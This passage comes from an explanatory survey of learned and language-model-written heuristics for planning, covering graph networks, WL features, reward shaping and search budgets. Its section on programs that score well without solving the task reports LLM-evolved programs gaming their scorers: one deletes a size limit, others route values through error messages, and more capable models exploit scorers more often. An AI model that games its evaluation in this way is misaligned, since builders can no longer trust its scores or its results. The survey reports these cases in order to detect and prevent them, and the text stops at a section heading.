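| Network, batched A* | 0.09 million, 2.26 s | 0.78 million, 42.07 s |

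Search with the network always expanded fewer nodes, but parallel IDA* with the table was fastest on both puzzles. Even with one GPU and 32 processor cores, the batched IDA* search was slower than ordinary IDA* with the table. A network is more likely to be worth using when the table would not fit in memory. For example, a table for all twelve edge pieces of the cube takes up 500 GB.

Another way to help a slow model is to call it less often. Wang and Trevizan (2025), in *Leveraging Action Relational Structures for Integrated Learning and Planning*, let the search choose an action one part at a time, first its type and then each object. Suppose there are three types of action, each taking two objects, with ten options for each object. An ordinary expansion evaluates 300 successors, while choosing the parts in turn takes 3 + 10 + 10 = 23 evaluations if the search never backtracks. This matters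 most in tasks like the largest in Childsnack, where a single state has millions of possible actions. Wang and Trevizan's planner beat the best previous learned heuristic on the 2023 competition tasks. It also solved more tasks than LAMA when benchmarks with very many actions per state were included.

### How graph networks work and where they fail

A graph network computes an estimate from the objects in a task and the facts that connect them. In the version that Borelli and colleagues adapted, it works as follows:

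1. Give every object a list of numbers, called its vector.
2. For every true fact and every goal, feed the vectors of its objects to a small network. There is one such network for each type of fact, and it outputs a *message* for each object.
3. For every object, add up the messages and feed the sum to another small network together with the object's old vector. The output is the new vector.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds, called layers.
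5. Transform the final vectors, add them up, and convert the sum into a single number, the heuristic value.

In symbols, if x_o is the vector of object o, one round replaces it with

x_o ← U(x_o, Σ m_q→o),

where the sum runs over all facts q that contain o, m_q→o is the message from q to o, and U is the network in step 3.

All facts of one type use the same small network, so the number of weights does not depend on the number of objects, but the running time does. Borelli and colleagues used 30 layers, so a state with 1,000 facts takes 30,000 message calculations. Using fewer layers is faster but limits how far information travels. With four layers, an object's vector depends only on objects at most four facts away, which is not enough to measure a long route on a map.

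Adding layers does not help when two states have the same local structure. Chen and colleagues give a pair of tasks that can be described as delivering letters. Two people, a and b, each hold a letter, and letter(x, y) means that x holds a letter addressed to y. The only action is to deliver a letter to its addressee. The goal is for a to deliver a letter to b and for b to deliver one to a.

- In one state, the facts are letter(a, b) and letter(b, a). Two deliveries reach the goal, so h* = 2.
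- In the other, the facts are letter(a, a) and letter(b, b). Each person holds a letter addressed to themselves, so the goal is unreachable and h* is infinite.

In both states, each person appears once as a holder and once as an addressee, and the goals are the same. If all objects start with the same vector, every message is identical in both states after any number of rounds, so the network must return the same estimate for a state two steps from the goal and for a dead end.

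Borelli and colleagues avoid this problem by filling half of each starting vector with random numbers. The vectors of a and b then differ, so the network can in principle detect whether a letter's holder and addressee are the same person. However, the estimate for a state then depends partly on the random numbers. Another remedy is to compute features for pairs of objects instead of single ones, but this takes much more time and memory.

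### WL features with a linear model

Weisfeiler-Leman (WL) features come from a similar process that uses labels instead of vectors. Suppose block a is on block b, and the goal is for b to be on a. The graph has four nodes: the two blocks, the true fact and the unmet goal. Each edge records whether the block comes first or second in the fact or goal. Every node starts with a label for its type. In each round, every node gets a new label based on its old label and its neighbours' labels.

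| Node | Starting label | Neighbours | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a | 1 (object) | 2 (a is first), 3 (a is second) | 4 |
| Block b | 1 (object) | 2 (b is second), 3 (b is first) | 5 |
| a is on b, true | 2 (true "on" fact) | 1 (first), 1 (second) | 6 |
| b is on a, unmet goal | 3 (unmet "on" goal) | 1 (first), 1 (second) | 7 |

Label 4 means "a block that is on top of another but should be underneath one". The features are the number of times each label has appeared, which here is 2 for label 1 and 1 for each of labels 2 to 7. The heuristic multiplies each count by a learned weight and adds up the results. A second round would produce labels that describe a larger neighbourhood.

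Chen and colleagues prove that, on the same graphs, WL features and message-passing networks can distinguish exactly the same pairs of tasks, so both fail on the letter example. A network can still represent more complicated functions of the features than a weighted sum can, but WL features are faster to compute. Chen and colleagues explain in their overview of graph learning that each WL round processes the same edges as a network layer but looks up labels in a table instead of multiplying matrices.

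The linear models on WL features from the previous section come from WL-GOOSE, the 2024 system that introduced these features to planning. The two versions trained in 0.2 and 3.8 seconds on average without a GPU. In Sokoban, the better one solved slightly more tasks than the FF heuristic, even though it expanded more states, because it evaluated each state faster.

The better WL-GOOSE model solved 502 of the 900 competition tasks, more than FF (430) but fewer than LAMA (557), one of the best classical planners. LAMA combines several heuristics and search techniques, while WL-GOOSE used plain greedy search. WL-GOOSE matched or beat LAMA in Blocksworld, Ferry, Miconic and Spanner, but it solved only 119 tasks in total in Rovers, Satellite and Transport, where LAMA solved 222.

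In numeric planning, the evidence for WL features is mixed. *Graph Learning for Numeric Planning* found them far more efficient than graph networks and better on new tasks. But on the six domains that both methods support, a network by Borelli and colleagues that represents numeric conditions directly solved 42 of 120 tasks, while the WL-based heuristic solved 36. In the Expedition domain, the WL-based search was about a thousand times faster per expansion but took three times as long overall, because it expanded 198,475 states on average, compared with 61 for the network.

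### A million planning runs

Building a model with WL features involves choosing many settings, such as the number of rounds and the training method. Chen (2025), in *Weisfeiler-Leman Features for Planning*, tested 1,152 combinations on the same 900 competition tasks, a total of 1,036,800 planned runs. Each run had one processor core, one minute and 4 GB of memory.

| Setting | Most tasks solved with this setting |
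|---|---|
| Ordinary WL features | 447 |
| Features that mark each object in turn | 311 to 314 |
| Features of pairs | 285 |
| One round | 447 |
| Two rounds | 421 |
| Four rounds | 410 |
| Eight rounds | 400 |
| Original WL-GOOSE settings (four rounds) | 398 |

Small, fast models did best. Models using the more expressive features, which can distinguish more states, solved far fewer tasks, and one round of relabelling worked better than four. There were exceptions, such as Blocksworld, where the best model with two rounds solved 66 tasks and the best with one round solved 50. The one-minute limit favours fast models, so more expressive features might do relatively better with more time. Chen also compared the settings on the test tasks, so the total of 447 solved tasks is probably a little higher than the same settings would achieve on new tasks.

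Ignoring how often a label occurs among a node's neighbours also helped. A floor with twelve waiting passengers then gets the same label as a floor with eight, which avoids some of the unknown patterns that appear in larger tasks. The best model with this change solved 447 tasks, compared with 440 without it.

Chen also found that training score, training time and model size did not correlate strongly with the number of tasks solved. Size had the strongest correlation, with larger models tending to solve slightly fewer tasks. One reason may be that the training score ignores the time the model takes per state. Running the search is therefore a better way to choose between models than comparing their training scores.

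### Heuristics that language models write

A language model can write a heuristic as a short program, which needs neither cost labels nor a GPU during the search. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, used a simple procedure:

1. Give the language model the rules of the domain, its smallest and largest training tasks, and the planner's code for representing tasks. Add two other domains with a finished heuristic for each, and a checklist of common mistakes.
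2. Send the same request 25 times, with enough randomness to get different programs.
3. Run greedy best-first search with each program on the training tasks, for up to five minutes per task.
4. Keep the program that solves the most tasks. If there is a tie, keep the faster one.

The language model never receives the results and is not used in the later searches. Most of the benefit came from the first five programs, but performance on Childsnack and Transport still improved when the number of programs rose from 20 to 25.

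Corrêa and colleagues tested five language models on eight competition domains. In a simple Python planner, the programs from DeepSeek R1 solved 373 of 720 tasks, and the FF heuristic solved 243. Programs from three other models solved between 283 and 305. Those from a small version of R1 solved only 214, largely because 64.5% of them crashed on every training task. That share was 8.5% for the full R1 and between 12.5% and 22% for the other three models. All the programs together cost about $7, most of it for R1, which took five to seven hours per domain.

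Corrêa and colleagues also compared the R1 programs with planners written in C++, which runs much faster than Python. The additive heuristic in this table estimates the cost of reaching each goal separately and adds up the estimates.

| Tasks solved out of 90 | FF, Python | R1 programs, Python | FF, C++ | Additive, C++ | WL-GOOSE, C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 24 | 66 | 27 | 44 | 72 |
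| Childsnack | 17 | 22 | 25 | 29 | 31 |
| Floortile | 10 | 4 | 12 | 14 | 2 |
| Miconic | 74 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Rovers | 28 | 32 | 34 | 33 | 37 |
| Sokoban | 31 | 30 | 36 | 33 | 38 |
| Spanner | 30 | 70 | 30 | 30 | 73 |
| Transport | 29 | 59 | 41 | 51 | 28 |
| Total | 243 | 373 | 295 | 324 | 371 |

When both ran in the same Python planner, the R1 programs did worse than FF only in Floortile and Sokoban. In Rovers, they were less accurate than FF but solved more tasks because they ran faster. FF solved 52 more tasks when moved from Python to C++, which shows how much planner speed matters.

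The R1 programs' advantage over the C++ heuristics comes from two domains, Blocksworld and Spanner. Without them, the R1 programs solved 237 tasks, while FF in C++ solved 238 and the additive heuristic solved 250. The R1 programs might do better in a faster planner, but Corrêa and colleagues did not test this.

Newer language models don't always write better heuristics. In *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics*, Tuisov, Vernik and Shleyfman (2025) had language models write heuristics in Rust, a fast compiled language, for 360 numeric tasks. Portfolios of ten heuristics written by GPT-4.1 solved 247 tasks, while those written by the newer GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 220 and 225. The best single classical heuristic solved 217. A portfolio of six classical heuristics solved 295, although its designers had picked them for their results on the same tasks. People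 had to translate each domain into Rust by hand.

### General heuristics and other results from 2026

In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) had language models write C++ heuristics that work in any domain, because a program for one domain is no help in another. They used OpenEvolve, which also evolved the pattern generators described earlier. Its archive again kept both slow but accurate programs and fast but rough ones. A quarter of each program's score depended on how many training tasks it solved and the rest on how quickly it solved them.

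The best evolved heuristic solved 368 of 720 test tasks in domains not used during evolution. The additive heuristic solved 352 and FF solved 350. Gestrin and Seipp highlighted this program because it did best on the test tasks among similar programs, so its lead of 16 tasks over the additive heuristic is probably somewhat inflated. These totals are not comparable with those of Corrêa and colleagues, in whose test FF in C++ solved only 295 tasks.

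The winning program is a version of FF with extra penalties, for example when several actions in its simplified plan change the same variable. It evolved from a heuristic that gives no guidance. Programs evolved from FF were less varied, and the best of them scored lower. One of these programs returns exactly the same values as FF but computes them faster. It solved 352 tasks, only two more than FF, so a modest speedup without better guidance gained very little here.

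Each run of 320 iterations cost between $16 and $33 on average. The language models produced a working program on the first attempt 79% of the time, and repairs fixed most of the rest. More reasoning effort made programs more likely to work but did not make the working ones better.

Language models have also written heuristics for hierarchical planning, where the domain includes instructions for breaking a large job into smaller ones. In *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026), the best generated heuristics together solved about as many tasks as the leading planner. They expanded fewer nodes than one standard heuristic on 81% of the tasks that both solved. To get this combined result, a user would need to know in advance which heuristic to pick.

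### Choosing under a time, memory and hardware limit

The time and memory limits determine how much time a heuristic can usefully take. Suppose a search has 30 minutes and 8 GB, each stored state takes 100 bytes, and each expansion adds ten new states. The memory is full after 8 million expansions. At 10 microseconds per expansion, this takes 80 seconds, leaving about 28 minutes unused. A better-informed heuristic could take up to 1,800 seconds / 8 million = 0.225 milliseconds per expansion without reducing the number of states the search can examine. With a slower one, the search runs out of time before it fills the memory.

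In Gestrin and Seipp's tests, searches using a very fast heuristic that only counts unmet goals ran out of memory on 336 tasks and out of time on 2. Searches using the FF heuristic ran out of memory on 3 and out of time on 318. A user whose searches mostly run out of memory should look for a more accurate heuristic, and one whose searches mostly run out of time should first try a faster heuristic or a faster implementation.

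The results above suggest these starting points:

| Situation | What to try first |
|---|---|
| Many small solved tasks from one domain, no GPU | Linear model on WL features, with one or two rounds |
| Known domain rules, no cost labels, a budget of a few dollars | About 25 programs from a language model, in a compiled language if possible |
| New domains that arrive without time for training | The additive heuristic, FF or an evolved general heuristic |
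| One fixed goal and many tasks | A compressed table if one fits in memory, otherwise a network with batches on a GPU |
| Goals or actions that depend on numeric conditions | A graph network, compared with a classical numeric heuristic |

If plans must be optimal, only the admissible designs described earlier are suitable, such as the programs with machine-checked proofs from Pereira and colleagues. Speed matters for these designs too, as seen with the slow cost-splitting network.

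The final choice should come from a trial on new tasks, some larger than the training tasks, with the same search, hardware and limits as in real use. If two candidates solve different tasks, it may be best to keep both and give each half the time, because halving the time usually loses few tasks. The original WL-GOOSE settings solved 502 of 900 tasks with 30 minutes per task, and 398 with one minute per task and half the memory. That is an average loss of about 21 tasks each time the limit is halved, so a second heuristic is worth including if it solves more than about 21 tasks that the first one misses.

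## Checking that the training reward leads to the goal

Some builders train a heuristic without cost labels. A program called an *agent* tries actions, receives a number called a *reward* after each one, and learns a value function from these rewards. If the reward is −1 per step until the goal, reversing the sign of the value gives a heuristic. With other rewards, the value may be only weakly related to the distance to the goal, and the agent can maximise its reward yet learn a policy that never solves the task.

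How to fix a reward depends on what is wrong with it. Builders often add a bonus to the *base reward*, the reward for the task itself, to speed up learning. If this bonus changes which policy is best, the builder can replace it with a form of bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged. If the base reward is for the wrong outcome, no bonus of that form can help, and the builder has to change the base reward. When a language model evolves programs to maximise a score, a program may score well without solving the task, and the builder then has to fix the code that computes the score.

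### A bonus for going in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) had an agent learn to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. One version was rewarded for moving towards the goal. According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024), this version rode in small circles, which earned unlimited reward without ever reaching the goal. The same paper retells a case from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), in which a soccer robot was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate. In both cases the learning worked, because circling and vibrating earned more reward than the intended behaviour.

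A small calculation shows how this happens. Suppose an agent gets 1 for each step closer to the goal, nothing for a step away, and 10 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode. A reward that arrives t steps later counts γ^t times as much, with γ = 0.99. An agent that moves back and forth forever gets the bonus on every second step, which adds up to

1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − γ²) ≈ 50.

Going straight to the goal from three steps away earns only 12.77, of which 9.80 comes from the goal. The loop earns more than this after 29 steps, so limiting episodes to 100 steps would not remove the incentive to loop. Raising the goal reward to 50 would make the direct route best again, but not at γ = 0.999, where the loop earns about 500.

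### Potential-based shaping

Subtracting 1 for each step away removes most of the profit, since the loop then earns about 0.5. Ng and colleagues found a form of bonus that removes it exactly. The builder chooses a function Φ of the state, called the *potential*, and adds to each step from s to s′ the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted bonuses are

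[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials between the first and the last each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The last term, γ^T Φ(s_T), is zero if the run ends at a goal with potential zero, and shrinks towards zero if the run never ends. In both cases the total bonus is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the start state.

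Let Φ be minus the distance to the goal. A step from distance 3 to distance 2 then earns −0.99 × 2 + 3 = 1.02, and the step back earns −0.99 × 3 + 2 = −0.97. Repeating this loop forever earns a discounted total of 3, the same as every other route from distance 3.

| Route from distance 3 | Goal reward only | Plus 1 per step closer | Plus potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal, 3 steps | 9.80 | 12.77 | 12.80 |
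| One step back on the way, 5 steps | 9.61 | 13.52 | 12.61 |
| Back and forth forever | 0 | 50.25 | 3.00 |

The simple bonus reverses the order of the three routes, while the potential-based bonus adds 3 to each and leaves the order unchanged. The same argument works from any state and for any potential, even a badly wrong one. Ng and colleagues also proved that every other bonus that depends only on the step taken changes the best policy in at least one task.

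The proof requires either γ < 1 or a task that eventually ends under every policy. Time limits also need care, because if an episode stops after N steps, the term γ^N Φ(s_N) remains, and the agent can influence it by choosing its final state.

Suppose the goal is too far away to reach in 20 steps, and the base reward gives 1 for fetching an object in the opposite direction. Fetching the object leaves the agent at distance 10, where the leftover term is −8.2. Walking towards the goal instead leaves it at distance 2, where the term is −1.6. This difference of 6.6 outweighs the reward of 1, so the agent ignores the object, even though it is the only source of base reward within reach.

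Forbes and colleagues describe the repair, which Grzes published in 2017. The program sets the potential to zero in the last state of every episode, whether or not that state is a goal. On the final step, the agent then earns −Φ(s), a bonus that grows with its distance from the goal. This bonus only returns what the agent lost earlier by moving away from the goal or staying far from it.

Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the potential may also change during training, provided the bonus uses each state's potential at the time the agent is in that state. A builder can therefore use a heuristic that is still being trained. However, a 2015 method for converting any bonus into potential-based form was later found to preserve the optimal choice only for the first action of a run.

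### Planning heuristics as potentials

Minus a heuristic is an obvious choice of potential. Gehring, Asai and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning*, tried this with the FF and additive heuristics and a base reward of −1 per step until the goal. A heuristic counts steps without discounting them, so they first converted it to

h_γ(s) = (1 − γ^h(s)) / (1 − γ).

For γ = 0.99, the conversion turns an estimate of 100 steps into 63.4. The result never exceeds 100, so even a dead end with an infinite estimate gets a finite potential. If the heuristic is exact, the agent has nothing to learn. Otherwise it learns a correction, which the search combines with the classical estimate. The conversion keeps the states in the same order, so it suits greedy search, but A* would need the combined estimate converted back into steps.

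Gehring and colleagues trained 20 networks per setting on small tasks from eight domains. They tested them with greedy best-first search on larger tasks, with at most 100,000 evaluations per task. These are average results with the additive heuristic:

| Tasks solved | Additive heuristic alone | Learned without shaping | Learned with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (250) | 126 | 73 | 187 |
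| Ferry (250) | 138 | 40 | 234 |
| Gripper (250) | 250 | 48 | 250 |
| Parking (700) | 607 | 1 | 619 |
| Logistics (250) | 106 | 0 | 54 |

Learning clearly improved on the additive heuristic in Blocksworld and Ferry. The gain in Parking was smaller than its standard error of 32 tasks, and the learned correction made the heuristic worse in Logistics. With FF as the potential, the number of solved tasks fell from 243 to 80 in Logistics and from 222 to 163 in Satellite.

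The gap between learning with and without shaping overstates how much the bonus helped the agent learn, because the shaped version also keeps the classical heuristic in its final estimate. The number of times the agent reached a goal during training is a fairer measure. Shaping with the additive heuristic raised this number from 362 to 527 in Blocksworld and from 93 to 502 in Logistics, but did not raise it in Visitall (211 without shaping, 198 with it). In Logistics, the bonus helped the agent solve small training tasks, but what the agent learned did not carry over to larger ones.

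*Potential-based Reward Shaping in Sokoban* (Yang, Preuss and Plaat, 2021) used A* to compute the distance for the shaping potential. With one box, the agent learned about four times as fast as without shaping. With two or three boxes, it learned to solve its training levels within 50,000 steps, while an agent without shaping solved only about 20% of them. The method needs a search that can already solve the level from the states the agent visits, so it can't be used on levels too hard for the search, where the agent most needs help.

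Their formula also leaves out γ, although they trained with γ = 0.99. The omission is equivalent to adding a penalty of 1% of the distance at every step. At distance 12 this is 0.12, slightly more than the game's own penalty of 0.1 per step. The extra penalty also encourages the agent to approach the goal, so it probably did little harm, but the proof no longer applies.

### What a poor potential costs

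A bad potential cannot change the best policy, but it can make that policy slower to learn. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that the bonus has the same effect on learning as starting the agent's estimates at the potential instead of at zero. The agent therefore has to correct any errors in the potential. If each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way to its correct value, an initial error of 50 takes 38 updates to fall below 1, and the agent may have to do this for every state with a wrong potential.

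Even adding a constant to the potential can affect learning speed. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the potential is minus the distance to the goal. At distance 150, a step away from the goal gets a bonus of 0.51 and a step closer gets 2.49. An agent whose estimates start at zero may try the step away first and keep repeating it because it scores above the untried actions. Adding 150 to the potential of every state except the last one in an episode changes the bonuses to −0.99 and 0.99. The best policy is the same, but a step away now scores below the untried actions, which gives the agent a reason to try them. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) derives how to choose such a constant and reports that it helped in several small environments.

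### Rewards written by language models

Language models usually write bonuses without the potential-based form, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write reward functions in Python and trained agents with them, mostly in small grid worlds. In DoorKey, for example, the agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal.

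One of the generated reward functions for DoorKey added 0.02 for every forward step. The agent learned to walk in circles and collected a high reward, but reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.02 at every step is worth up to 2, while the goal in these grid worlds is worth at most 1. Other functions used the wrong numbers for actions or relied on information that the environment did not provide.

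To repair such functions, Wang and colleagues trained an agent for 500 episodes and measured its average reward and success rate. They sent these numbers to the language model with a warning about the likely fault, and asked it to rewrite the function. The program repeated this up to three times before the full training run.

| Success rate (%) | No bonus | Written once | After repairs | Written by people |
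|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

In LavaGap and FourRooms, the agent did better with no bonus at all, even after the repairs.

Much of the improvement seems to come from telling the language model about common faults rather than diagnosing the particular fault. When the model received only the two numbers, success fell to 68.6% in DoorKey and 11.5% in KeyCorridor. When it also received a general list of common faults, success was 87.6% and 70.7%. Wang and colleagues then gave three language models the list and a full description of the environment from the start. The code no longer misused the environment's functions, and none of the six gains from later repairs was statistically significant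 after correction for multiple comparisons.

When Wang and colleagues combined five DoorKey reward functions with five random seeds, the choice of function accounted for about 96% of the variation in success. If an agent fails with a generated reward, trying another reward therefore makes more sense than repeating the training with the same one. Generating three functions and keeping the one that did best in a short trial led to 92.3% success in DoorKey, almost as high as with the repairs.

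### A base reward for the wrong outcome

Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies under the base reward, even if that ranking is wrong. Suppose the base reward is −1 per step, and the program ends the episode at a goal or when it detects a dead end. In a Spanner task, the worker might need 20 steps to tighten all the nuts but only 2 to get stuck by walking past a spanner it needs. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return is about −18 for solving the task and −2 for getting stuck, so the best policy under this reward is to get stuck as fast as possible. Potential-based shaping adds the same amount to both returns, so it doesn't change their ranking. The builder should instead give a reward of −1/(1 − γ) = −100 for entering a dead end, which equals the return from taking steps forever without reaching the goal.

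Partial credit can cause a similar fault. Suppose a Sokoban reward gives 1 for each box placed on its target, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. One policy places two boxes after 10 and 20 steps but blocks the third, and earns 0.90 + 0.82 = 1.72. Another solves the level by placing three boxes after 60, 80 and 100 steps, but earns only 1.36. A reward given only when all the boxes are in place would give the second policy the higher return. Agents may then need much longer to find their first reward, though a potential-based bonus can help.

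*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applies sanity checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and finds several common flaws. One simple test is to write down a few runs that are easy to rank from best to worst, such as a quick solution, a slow solution and a failure, and check that their total rewards follow the same order.

### Programs that score well without solving the task

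When a language model evolves programs, the score takes the place of the reward. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) evolved programs that decide which parts of a language model's working memory to discard, and scored them by how well the model still answered questions. One change deleted the code that limited how much to keep, so the program kept everything and got a very high score. Poudel and colleagues fixed the scorer by first checking the size and form of each program's output and rejecting invalid outputs, however good the answers were.

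Better language models may make this problem worse. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) evolved programs that pack 26 circles into a square and found that more capable models exploited the scorer more often. A single program with an inflated score can do lasting damage because the search keeps selecting it as a parent. Their system therefore has a second agent read each new program and exclude any that exploit the scorer.

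*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who used Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, reports that an automatic review of each experiment before it ran caught many common exploits, but others often emerged during the run. Users did better when they watched a short run, corrected the score and started again.

Some protections are technical. *Progress over Points* (2025) has language models speed up the training of a small network. When the scorer runs a program, it replaces any data or error formula in the program with its own. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) reports an audit of 90 runs that evolved heuristics. Error messages revealed the location of the scorer's files in 120 of 131 failed evaluations, but no program used this to read the hidden test tasks. In two runs, programs were written to put computed values into error messages, because the system returned error messages to the language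 model but not printed output.

Evolved planning heuristics make it harder to fake a solution, because the planner itself applies the rules and tests for the goal. A badly chosen score can still reward the wrong behaviour. If the score counts only expansions, a heuristic can run a complete search inside every evaluation and return the exact distance. The planner then needs very few expansions but may take longer overall than before. A program can also score well by storing solutions to the training tasks. The pattern-generator score described earlier had a milder fault, in that it gave an unsolved task almost as much credit as one solved just within the limits.

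### Checks to run before training

Summing the reward around short loops takes only a few lines of code. If one round of a loop takes k steps and earns a discounted reward of L, repeating it forever earns L / (1 − γ^k). The builder should compare this with the reward for going to the goal from the same state. Standing still and moving back and forth between two neighbouring states are good loops to check first, since they would have revealed the flaws in both the simple distance bonus and the bonus for forward steps.

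A stricter test applies if the bonus is supposed to be potential-based. The program generates random complete episodes from one start and adds up the discounted bonus in each, leaving out the base reward. Each total must equal −Φ(s₀), apart from rounding. This test detects a missing γ, a potential that is not zero at the end of an episode, and special rules for certain states. Yang and colleagues, for example, used a separate rule for steps into unsolvable states. Ignoring discounting, if an agent starts 10 steps from the goal, the bonus totals −11 if it enters an unsolvable state at once and 7 if it does so one step before the goal.

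If a task is small enough to list every state, a program can calculate the exact best policy for the full reward and follow it from each state. If the policy fails to reach a goal from a state where one is reachable, the reward is at fault, because no network was involved. This test does not measure the errors a network will make, which a search can magnify.

A short training run can then show whether reward and success rise together. Wang and colleagues flagged a reward function if the average reward was above 0.5 while the success rate was below 20%. These thresholds need adjusting for each task. In KeyCorridor, switching this warning off raised success from 71% to 100% in a test with only three runs, which suggests that the warning had led the language model to rewrite functions that were working. In simulated running tasks, which have no definition of success, the warning appeared every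 time, and the language model removed useful parts of the reward.

Before evolving programs, the builder can test the scorer on programs that should score low: one that returns zero for every state, one that crashes, one that uses up all the allowed time, and one that recognises the training tasks and returns stored answers. If any of them scores well, the builder should fix the scorer first. After the run, the builder should test the best programs on new tasks and with a separately written scorer, and someone should read their code.

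## Testing whether more search makes decisions worse

Even a network trained with the right reward makes errors, and a search can magnify them. The search compares many states and keeps those with the best scores, so it favours states that the network overrates. A heuristic overrates a state when its estimate is too low, so even an admissible heuristic can overrate states.

In classical planning, states that the heuristic overrates usually only slow the search. The search tests for the goal without using the heuristic, so raising the limit on expansions cannot lose a plan that the same search found under a lower limit. More search can make decisions worse when the score alone determines a choice that no rule checks. *Beam search*, for example, keeps a fixed number of the best-scoring partial solutions at each step and permanently discards the rest. A game program plays the move that its search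 rates highest, and many language-model systems return the answer with the highest score.

### The best score is often the most overrated

Suppose a search compares equally good options, and each score is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The option with the best score is the one with the largest error. That error averages about 1.5 with 10 options, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000. The error of an option picked at random averages zero.

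Real options differ in quality, so a high score partly reflects a high true value. If the true values also vary normally with a standard deviation of 1, half of the winner's lead over the average is error. The best of 100 options scores about 3.5 above the average, but its true value is only about 1.8 above the average. The best of 10 has a true value about 1.1 above the average, so comparing more options still leads to a better choice, although the winner's score overstates its true value by more.

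More search can make the choice worse if the scoring errors are larger on wrong candidates than on correct ones. Suppose half of the candidates are correct, and correct candidates score 1 on average while wrong ones score 0. The table compares equal errors with errors that are twice as large on wrong candidates.

| Number of candidates | Winner is correct, all errors have standard deviation 1 | Winner is correct, wrong candidates have standard deviation 2 |
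|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 63% | 59% |
| 10 | 83% | 47% |
| 100 | 94% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 0.3% |

In the last column, choosing the highest-scoring candidate helps when there are a few candidates but does great harm when there are many. Among 1,000 candidates, the highest scores come from extreme errors, nearly all of them on wrong candidates. Learned scores may behave like this because their training data often comes from good solutions and contains few of the odd states that a wide search generates.

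### How often Sokoban states are misordered

Czechowski, Odrzygóźdź and colleagues (2021), in *Subgoal Search For Complex Reasoning Tasks*, measured the errors of a network that estimates the distance to the solution in Sokoban. Around each sampled state, they collected the states within three steps that were equally far from the solution. The estimates within such a group had an average standard deviation of 2.43, while moving one step closer to the solution improved the estimate by only 1.34 on average.

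If the errors are normal and independent, the difference between two estimates has a standard deviation of 2.43 × √2 ≈ 3.44. A state one step closer to the solution than another then gets the worse estimate with probability Φ(−1.34/3.44), or about 35%. For a state four steps closer, the expected difference is 4 × 1.34 = 5.36, and the probability falls to about 6%. Neighbouring Sokoban states look alike, so their errors are probably correlated, and the real rate for a single pair may be lower.

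But a search compares each state with many others, so misorderings are still common. Czechowski and colleagues found a 64% chance that at least one state in the group scored better than the sampled state's best immediate neighbour. For states four steps closer to the solution, the chance was 29%.

### When wider beams help language models

Language-model reasoning provides direct evidence about search budgets because a program can easily check the answers to many test questions. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) tested beam search on 5,975 questions. At width k, the search extends each of k partial solutions in k ways and keeps the k highest-scoring of the k² results. One version scored each partial solution by the language model's confidence in the text. The other used a *process reward model*, a network trained to judge whether a reasoning step is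 correct.

| Correct answers (%) | Confidence, width 1 | Confidence, width 4 | Step scores, width 1 | Step scores, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

If the runs are independent, the drops for Llama and Mistral are only about 1.5 and 1.2 times their standard errors, so neither alone is strong evidence of harm. The contrast between the two scores is clearer.

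Dalal and colleagues also derive a largest useful number of candidates,

n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²),

where Δ is the difference in true quality between correct and wrong candidates and σ is the standard deviation of the errors. The limit is about 3 candidates when Δ/σ is 1, 8 when it is 2, and 91 when it is 3. Beyond this point, the best wrong candidate is expected to score higher than the correct one.

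This formula assumes exactly one correct candidate, however many the search generates. If a larger pool also contains more correct candidates, equal errors never make the choice worse, as the middle column of the earlier table shows. A real drop in accuracy must therefore have another cause, such as larger errors on wrong steps or a scorer that rates fluent text above correct reasoning. Dalal and colleagues describe their limit as cautious, and their advice to improve the scorer before widening the search still makes sense.

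### Guided search against repeated sampling

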